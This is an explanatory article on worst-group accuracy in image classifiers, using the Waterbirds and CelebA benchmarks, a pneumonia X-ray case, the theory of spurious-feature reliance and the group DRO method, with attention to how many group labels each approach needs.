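# Worst-group accuracy in image classifiers: how few group labels are enough?

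## Groups, spurious attributes and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled examples, adjusting the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which properties of an image the network should use. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then misclassify a cow standing on sand. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation, or a shortcut. The failure is easy to miss because the images that expose it are rare and have little effect on average accuracy.

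Several methods for repairing the failure work well, but the earliest ones needed someone to label the misleading cue on every training image. Much of the later research has focused on reducing the number of these labels needed.

### Waterbirds

The standard test bed is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They built it from two older collections, using the outlines supplied with one set of photographs to cut out the birds and paste them onto scenery from the other. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795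 training images show a waterbird on land.

The background is the *spurious attribute*, a property of the image that correlates with the class label in the training data but does not define the class. The bird's shape is a *core feature*, a property that defines the class. We write $y$ for the class label and $a$ for the value of the spurious attribute. A *group* is the set of images that share the same pair $g = (y, a)$, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A *group label* is an annotation of $a$ which, together with $y$, determines the image's group. A *pseudo-group label* is a group label predicted by a model rather than supplied by a person.

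Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *minority groups*. They have few training images, and their backgrounds are typical of the other class. *Group balance* is how close the groups are to equal size. It is very low in the Waterbirds training set, where the largest group is 62 times the size of the smallest.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Standard training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Take $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. ERM looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

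$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Every image has equal weight in the training loss, so a group's total weight is proportional to its size. Waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the weight, which is partly why the network does badly on them.

*Worst-group accuracy* ignores group size. It is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

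$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

The two measures can differ greatly. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with ERM and reported its accuracy on each group. The table shows these accuracies with the group sizes, which *ExMap* (2024) lists for every part of the dataset.

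| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 96.3% |

Weighting each accuracy by the size of its training group gives the average:

$$\frac{3498(0.993) + 184(0.733) + 56(0.726) + 1057(0.963)}{4795} \approx \frac{4667}{4795} \approx 97.3\%$$

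The worst-group accuracy is 72.6%, so the same classifier is wrong on more than a quarter of waterbirds on land. On 4,795 images with the same mix of groups as the training set, it would make about 128 mistakes, half of them in the two minority groups, which make up 5% of the images. These groups have little effect on the average accuracy, which would still be 96.5% if the classifier got every waterbird on land wrong.

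The average accuracy is weighted by the group sizes in the training set because the test set has a different mix. Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over land and water in the validation and test sets, then reweighted the average to show what a user would see if the training mix persisted. Without the reweighting, the classifier above scores 85.9% on the test set. They rebalanced the groups so that they could measure accuracy on the rare ones. With 642 test images of waterbirds on land, the sampling error on that group's 72.6% accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points. A test set with the training mix would have had about 68 such images and an error of over 5 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between competing methods.

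Worst-group accuracy also limits how far accuracy can fall if the mix of groups changes after deployment, provided the images within each group stay of the same kind. Accuracy on the new mix is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them, even if every image shows a waterbird on land. This limit applies only to the groups that have been defined. A classifier with excellent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may still depend on some other cue that all four groups share.

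One caution about the baseline. ERM is not a single number on this benchmark, even with the same type of network. Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with default settings, Liu and colleagues got 72.6%, and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. The averages in the three papers lie within a point of one another. A method's gain over ERM therefore means little unless the same paper ran both. (Some of the Waterbirds labels are also wrong, which matters once methods differ by only a point or two.)

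### CelebA

The other benchmark that nearly every paper uses comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour (blond or not) the class and gender the spurious attribute. The accuracies below again come from Liu and colleagues.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images | ERM test accuracy |
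|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 95.1% |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 99.3% |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 89.1% |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 47.2% |

The training set has 162,770 images, and the average accuracy is 95.6%. On blond men the classifier does slightly worse than a coin toss.

The correlation is lopsided, unlike the one in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men are blond, so "man" is a strong clue to "not blond". But "woman" is a weak clue to hair color, since 24% of the women are blond and women with darker hair are the largest group. The correlation causes problems almost entirely for blond men.

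Worst-group accuracy is also harder to measure on CelebA. Researchers can't make more photographs of blond men by pasting images together, as they can for waterbirds on land, so the validation and test sets have the same skew as the training set. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, including 133 of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. The CelebA validation set has 19,867 images, but only 182 show blond men. The test set has 180, so a difference of one percentage point in this group's accuracy is about two photographs.

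### A case from medicine

Both benchmarks are somewhat contrived, but the same problem occurs in hospital data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital itself was a strong clue to the diagnosis. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals pooled, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in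 Indiana. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of each X-ray, and a network can detect the differences between sites' tokens, though most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital. Resampling gave the best evidence that the hospital was driving the result. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the score on the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score on Indiana fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but this gap of more than 0.25 between the two hospitals and Indiana is well outside the margin of error.

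### What a group label costs

The hospital was on record, but the Mount Sinai images contained another cue that nobody had noted as a problem. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, the emergency images were archived with inverted colours, and pneumonia rates differed between the two departments' patients. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand. Somebody has to suspect that an attribute matters before anyone can label it, and Liu and colleagues concede that identifying such attributes may be hard in real applications.

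Datasets come with class labels because the class is what the developer wants to predict. They usually have no labels for the background, the scanner or the lighting, so somebody has to go back over the images to add them. The images that matter most are also scarce. An annotator who already knows which images show waterbirds still has to look through about 1,000 of them to find 50 waterbirds on land.

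The work grows quickly when several attributes may be spurious. Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so five attributes and two classes make 64 groups, many of which will be tiny or empty. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, point out that no realistic dataset can cover all the combinations. They add that privacy rules may make sensitive attributes unavailable and that annotators have their own biases.

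CelebA's "Male" label records how somebody classified a face from its appearance. According to *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset, the documentation has little on who assigned the labels, how they settled ambiguous cases, or how consistent they were. One of the field's two main benchmarks therefore has group labels of uncertain quality. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) say that group labels are rarely available in practice and that annotating by hand is often infeasible.

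### Where the labels go

A developer can spend group labels in four places, and the bill differs a lot between them.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a classifier to minimize the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training image, which means 4,795 labels for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA.

Every method has settings to choose, such as how long to train and how strongly to penalize large weights. Developers usually try several combinations and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This takes 1,199 group labels for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA, unless they use only part of the set. Liu and colleagues chose even their ERM baseline's settings by worst-group accuracy.

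Last-layer retraining corrects a trained network by replacing its final linear layer and keeping the rest fixed. The developer fits the new layer on a *held-out set* of labelled images that were not used in the first round of training, and uses group labels to make the groups in that set equal in size. In most papers, the held-out set is the benchmark's validation set.

*Final testing.* Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test images. These labels do not improve the classifier, and papers do not count them as a cost, but a hospital that wants to know whether its own classifier is safe still has to pay for them.

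Methods advertised as needing no group labels often avoid them only in training. The full title of *Just Train Twice* refers to better results "without Training Group Information", and the method still depends on group labels for choosing its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of their ERM baseline. Tsirigotis and colleagues argue that methods presented as working without group labels generally depend on them in this way. They use "any" in their own title to cover group labels for training and validation, but not for testing.

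Results tables also obscure how methods use group labels. Those in *ExMap* and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) have one mark for training labels and one for validation labels. Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining therefore look identical, although Just Train Twice uses the validation labels only to choose among finished models, while last-layer retraining uses them to build the set on which it trains the model's last layer.

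A balanced validation set can also supply group information without any group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that can run with group labels at the testing stage only, and reports strong worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in that mode. It also gives the likely reason, which is that the Waterbirds validation set has fairly balanced groups. Sagawa and colleagues balanced them using the known background of every image. They warned at the time that a validation set in practice would probably have the same skew as the training data, making it harder and noisier to choose settings. Delzer and Bender tested that situation with small datasets, leaving the spurious correlation in the validation images. So few minority images remained that choosing settings became unreliable, even for methods that had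 correct group labels.

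## Why standard training fails on small groups

A bird's shape is enough to tell whether it is a waterbird, so a classifier that used only the bird could do equally well in all four groups. Networks trained with ERM still depend on the background, partly because it is good evidence about the class in the training mixture. The way large networks fit the exceptions and the order in which they learn features also contribute. These causes overlap, but they call for different fixes, which need different numbers of group labels.

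### The background is good evidence

Take a simplified Waterbirds in which the two classes are equally common and the background matches the class in 95% of images. Suppose also that within each class the background is unrelated to how the bird looks. Bayes' rule then adds up the evidence from the two sources:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{image})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{landbird})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{background}\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{background}\mid\text{landbird})}$$

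The background term is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ for water and $-2.94$ for land. Suppose a waterbird is on land, and its shape alone would make it 90% likely to be a waterbird. Its bird term is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, so the total is about $-0.75$, and the best available prediction is "landbird", with 68% confidence. For the same bird on water, the prediction would be "waterbird", with 99.4% confidence. On land, the best prediction is "waterbird" only if the shape alone makes that more than 95% likely.

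The real training set is more skewed against waterbirds, because it has 3,682 landbirds and only 1,113 waterbirds. On land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3,498 to 56, so the log-odds against a waterbird are 4.13. On water backgrounds, waterbirds outnumber landbirds 1,057 to 184, so the log-odds against a landbird are only $\ln(1057/184) = 1.75$. Real networks don't follow these odds closely, since the ERM classifier of Liu and colleagues did about equally badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

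Using the background can reduce average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so using the feature can improve predictions as long as the test data have the same mixture of groups as the training data. Collecting ten times as many images with that mixture would not change the 2.94.

This explanation works only where the evidence from the bird is weak. That is sometimes the case, because some birds are small or half hidden and a network's features capture shape imperfectly. But a large network can classify every training image correctly, including all the waterbirds on land. It evidently does this in a way that fails on new images of waterbirds on land.

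### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, set out a model simple enough to show how this can happen. The class $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and an image has three parts:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}),\qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right)$$

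The core coordinate is a noisy measurement of the class, and the spurious coordinate is a much less noisy measurement of the background. The $N$ noise coordinates contain no information about either and represent the incidental details that make each photograph unique.

The classifier is linear, with weights $w$. When $N$ is far larger than the number of images, the noise vectors of any two images are almost at right angles. Adding $\alpha\, x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}}$ to the weights therefore shifts the output on image $i$ by about $\alpha\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and hardly changes the output on any other image. This is memorization, because it corrects the output on one training image without improving the output on new ones. Each memorized image adds about $\alpha^2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared length of $w$.

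With so many coordinates, countless classifiers fit the training set perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, moves towards the direction of one in particular, the classifier with the smallest norm that satisfies

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \quad\text{for every training image } i.$$

The left side is the image's *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. Memorizing costs norm, so training tends towards classifiers that memorize few images. Now compare two ways of fitting $n$ images, $n_{\min}$ of which are in the minority groups. For positive constants $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$, Sagawa and colleagues showed that some classifier that ignores the core coordinate, and every classifier that ignores the spurious one, satisfy respectively

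$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

To fit the training data, a classifier that relies on the background has to memorize only the images whose background suggests the wrong label, whereas one that relies on the bird has to memorize images from every group, because the bird's features are sometimes misleading in all of them.

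In Waterbirds the exceptions are 240 of 4,795 images, or 5%. Suppose the core coordinate had $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$. It would then have the wrong sign in 16% of images, about 760 of them, and no weight on that coordinate could correct them. Memorizing 240 images takes less norm than memorizing 760, so the background wins. If the bird misled on well under 5% of images, the comparison would probably go the other way. (The formal theorem covers a more lopsided case, with at most one minority image in 2,001. There the large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong.)

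Sagawa and colleagues varied model size in their experiments. For CelebA, they trained a small image network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from a frozen network's output. They compared ERM with reweighting, which divides each image's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally. Reweighting requires a group label on every training image.

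| Training | CelebA worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, all sizes | below 50% | about 56% |
| Reweighting, best small model | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Reweighting, large models with no training errors | below 40% at the largest sizes | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy rose with model size throughout. Plain ERM did badly at every size, so memorization cannot be the whole reason it fails on small groups. A small model that can't fit every image fails to fit the minority images because they have so little weight in the loss, which is the statistical cause again. Memorization explains only why reweighting helps a small model and does so little for a large one. Once a model can bring every image's loss close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 20 has little effect. In the linear model, the weighted and unweighted versions converge to the same classifier.

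Sagawa and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 3,000 simulated data points, with a 10% minority and a core signal much noisier than the spurious one. The best small model reached 71.5% worst-group accuracy, while very large models reached about 45%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the spurious signal with noise or made the groups equal in size.

Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, then trains with ordinary ERM. This left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds, and larger models then did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large model reached 84.9% on the worst group and 88.9% on average, against 74.4% and 88.7% for the best small model trained with reweighting on all the data. Subsampling works where reweighting fails because it removes the majority images that a bird classifier would otherwise have to memorize. It still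 requires group labels to determine which images to discard.

Sagawa and colleagues note that their model assumes the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, whereas in photographs the core feature may be accurate but more complicated.

### Simple features come first

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest features need one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

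In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles between images left their outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits made the outputs random. The networks could have learned the vehicles, since one of them scored 95.4% when the vehicle was the only useful information.

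In a second experiment, which bears more directly on Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that was right 95% of the time with several complex, seven-band features that were always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100% on new data. When the simple feature was added, the networks relied only on it and scored about 95%. Neither log-odds nor core noise can explain this, because the complex features predicted the label perfectly. The networks also scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had memorized most of the examples where the simple feature was wrong.

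This *simplicity bias* is extreme on synthetic data, but its strength on photographs is less certain. Work on last-layer retraining established that networks trained on the standard benchmarks learn core features as well as spurious ones. A spurious cue can also lower worst-group accuracy without being especially quick to learn. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two versions of a dataset, one with a cue that networks learn early and one with a more varied cue that they learn later, though still before the class itself. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 21.9% with the early cue and 29.3% with the later one, while its average accuracy was about 96% with both.

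### Geometric and statistical skews

Linear classifiers trained with ERM can come to rely on the background even when a linear boundary on the core features would classify every image correctly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two ways this can happen.

The *geometric skew* resembles the memorization argument but doesn't need a noisy core feature. Separating more images with a margin of at least 1 takes a larger norm, as Nagarajan and colleagues observed on both digits and photographs. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the norm needed to separate the whole training set with core features alone, $\|w_{\min}\|$ the norm needed for just the minority images, and $r$ the ratio of $\|w_{\min}\|$ to $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. It costs less to let the background handle the majority and fit only the minority with core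 features. With the background coded as $\pm1$, its weight in the minimum-norm classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At $r = 0.04$ the weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then reduces the margin by at least 1.2, enough to reverse a prediction whose margin was 1. As the groups approach equal size, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

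The *statistical skew* comes from stopping training after a finite time. In the simplest version of the problem, the core coordinate equals $y$, and the background equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The minimum-norm classifier gives the background zero weight. But at the start of training all images have the same loss, so the first step moves the core weight in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0.9 at $p = 0.95$. Later steps could undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls.

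This case has an exact solution with the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss. The background weight settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, half the log-odds, or 1.47, and stays there. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. At time 1,000 the background weight is 24% of the core weight, and at time 1,000,000 it is still 11%. The model classifies every image in this toy dataset correctly at both times. The skew causes errors on images where the bird is so faint that the background weight determines the prediction.

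To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a helpful cue and one with a misleading cue. They duplicated the helpful copies until there were ten for every misleading one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the original set.

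### The objection from margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that these failures are due more to the training procedure than to the data. The bird determines the label in Waterbirds, and hair colour determines it in CelebA. The ideal predictor for the training mixture therefore doesn't use the background, and the log-odds argument doesn't apply to it. They attribute the failures to gradient descent's tendency to maximize the smallest margin.

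In one example, a linear classifier is trained on 1,000 images with 300 coordinates each, so it has fewer weights than training images. One coordinate predicts the class perfectly. Another is a shortcut that is right 90% of the time and is ten times larger, and the other 298 are noise. The classifier fits every training image, but its accuracy falls below 40% when the shortcut's correlation with the class reverses. Because the shortcut coordinate is large, a small weight on it produces a large margin. The classifier can then use the noise coordinates to memorize the roughly 100 images where the shortcut is wrong, although there are too few noise coordinates to memorize all 1,000.

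Puli and colleagues prove that, when a model has fewer coordinates than there are images, a classifier with the same margin on every image must use only the perfect feature. They tried four losses that penalize margins beyond a threshold. When group labels were used only to choose settings, these losses raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% under ERM to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Without group labels, they raised it from 69.1% to between 74.5% and 78.7% on Waterbirds, and from 57.5% to between 70.3% and 76.7% on CelebA. These figures are averages over two runs, but every loss improved accuracy in all three comparisons.

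The objection is right that a skewed dataset doesn't force a classifier to use the background, but it would be wrong to conclude that the data plays no part. The theorem in Puli and colleagues requires the exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the training set, and subsampling repairs much of the damage without changing the loss. The largest-margin classifier also can't explain the duplication experiment, because duplicating images doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin.

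It is also unclear how well margin maximization describes real networks. The networks in Shah and colleagues had small margins because they ignored complex features that would have widened them. Puli and colleagues reply that simplicity bias describes only early training and can't explain their own example, where both features are linear. That is fair for the example, but it doesn't explain the small margins. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) measured margins while retraining the final layer on benchmark data. They found that convergence to the largest-margin classifier was extremely slow and that the smallest margin predicted group accuracy poorly.

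Later evidence supports the broader claim, that the training procedure matters, better than the specific one about margins. Puli and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They attribute this to large values of these settings limiting the margins. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) proposes another mechanism. In a network trained on coloured digits, occasional large updates reset neurons that had come to depend on colour, presumably after errors on minority images. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. In synthetic tests in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), models trained with the widely used optimizer Adam learned the core features better and relied less on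 the spurious ones than models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

### Learning both features at once

Later theory examines how a network learns the two features together during training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses datasets built from strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, in which the core and spurious features are both functions of some of the entries. If one part of the network has already learned the spurious feature, which agrees with the class with probability $p$, the best output for that part is again the log-odds, $\pm\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or $\pm 2.94$ at $p = 0.95$.

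This slows the learning of the core feature, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes plain. The training signal from an image is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. That probability is now 0.05 on majority images and 0.95 on minority images, so the average signal is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095.$$

Without the cue, the signal would be 0.5. The cue shrinks it to $4p(1-p)$ of that size, which is 19% here and 4% at $p = 0.99$. Half of the remaining signal comes from the minority images. In Waterbirds, 240 images would push the model towards relying on the bird as much as the other 4,555 do.

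With an unlimited supply of fresh data, the network eventually learns the core feature, even at $p = 0.99$ in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. With limited data, the delay leads to worse final performance. The network also keeps the spurious feature, mostly in separate neurons. When the two features were similar in complexity, the networks learned them at the same time instead of learning the spurious one first.

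*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the spurious feature dominates early training in a simplified regime where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop that simplification in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the class depends on whether two coordinates match, so neither is useful alone, but a third coordinate provides a simple cue. They prove that a two-layer network learns this cue exponentially fast. The large margins on majority examples then suppress the core feature. If the minority's share shrinks quickly enough as the number of coordinates grows, minority accuracy goes to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the class without the cue.

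For a fixed minority share, the evidence consists of simulations and an idealized calculation for one neuron, without a full proof. In the calculation, where $p$ is the majority share, the cue's contribution settles at $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the core feature then grows at the rate $2p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ until it overtakes the cue. From a starting core weight of 0.01, this takes about three times as long with a 1% minority as with a 5% minority, and about 22 times as long with a 0.1% minority. These ratios suggest that when the minority group is already very small, a few images more or fewer matter a great deal, though the ratios shouldn't be read as forecasts for a ResNet.

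### What each cause implies for a repair

If the correlation between background and label in the training data causes the failure, the mixture of groups has to change. In a balanced dataset, the background's log-odds are $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so the classifier gains nothing by using it. Changing the mixture requires either knowing the groups in order to balance them or finding images from elsewhere that break the correlation. Average accuracy on the original mixture may drop, since the background was a helpful cue there.

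Reweighting the loss to balance the groups is unreliable when the network memorizes every training image. Discarding majority-group images works better, as does regularizing strongly enough to prevent a perfect fit. Group DRO also needs this regularization. Another option is to correct the network using held-out images it has not memorized, adjusting so few weights that it can't easily memorize those images either.

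If a network learns the background first, its early mistakes fall mainly on minority images and can serve as pseudo-group labels, which reduces the need for real ones. Just Train Twice depends on this and is less reliable when the cue takes longer to learn. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the fast cue and 55.8% with the slow one. Networks also keep the two features in largely separate neurons, so a new final layer can give the background less weight without relearning the bird. Qiu and colleagues found that even a small balanced set brought most of the improvement. But a final layer can't recover a core feature that the network never learned, which is a risk when the minority groups are nearly empty.

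Changing the loss, the learning rate or the optimizer needs no group labels for training, so it is the easiest thing to try. As with Just Train Twice, though, group labels on the validation set still help in choosing the settings. On CelebA, the ERM baseline in Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% worst-group accuracy when its settings were chosen with those labels and 57.5% when they were chosen without them.

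## Group DRO: a group label on every training image

Group DRO began as a way to handle changes in class frequencies and data sources. Sagawa and colleagues adapted it to large image networks in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender point out that it needs group labels on the validation images as well as the training images, a total of 5,994 for Waterbirds and 182,637 for CelebA. Researchers usually compare methods that need fewer group labels against group DRO, and in 2026 Garg and colleagues still used it as their only baseline with full group labels.

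### The objective

Distributionally robust optimization starts from a set of distributions that the test data might follow and trains for the worst of them. If the set includes everything close to the training data, many of its members are implausible and the classifier becomes too cautious. Group DRO allows only mixtures of the known groups. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training images in group $g$, and let $q$ be a set of non-negative weights, one per group, that add up to 1. The objective is

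$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Training for the worst possible mixture is therefore the same as training for the worst group. Users of the trained classifier supply only the image, not its group label.

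### The algorithm

An obvious approach would be to find the worst group at every step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a running weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and then a random image $(x, y)$ from that group.
2. Raise the group's weight according to the loss on the image: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y))$.
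3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the step sizes. In practice each step uses a batch of images.

Suppose all four Waterbirds weights are 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. That group's weight rises to $0.25 \times e^{0.2} = 0.305$. The weights now add up to 1.055, so the algorithm divides each one by 1.055, which gives 0.289 for waterbirds on land and 0.237 for each of the other groups.

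Each update changes the weights only slightly, but the changes compound. Suppose the losses for the other three groups are 0.9 for landbirds on water, 0.2 for waterbirds on water and 0.05 for landbirds on land. If all four losses stayed the same while the algorithm drew ten images from each group, waterbirds on land would reach 61% of the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM. The other three groups would have 20%, 10% and 9%, respectively. In real training, the network responds to the weights, so the loss on waterbirds on land falls and their weight grows more slowly. The weights settle when all the groups that still have weight reach the same loss.

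For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The algorithm's running time is within 5% of ordinary training's, so nearly all the extra work is in labeling the images by group.

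### Why it needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues started with a pretrained ResNet-50 and first trained it to convergence with the usual small L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the weights. This took 300 passes through Waterbirds and 50 through CelebA. To keep the network from fitting every image, they then tried either increasing the L2 penalty, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or stopping after a single pass. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

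| Dataset and regularization | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, default | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
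| CelebA, one pass | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With default settings, both methods classify almost every training image correctly, and on CelebA they have the same worst-group test accuracy. As with reweighting, the group weights in group DRO have little effect once the loss is close to zero on every image. If every group's loss is 0.001, step 2 multiplies each weight by about 1.0001, and the gradients are tiny whatever the weights are.

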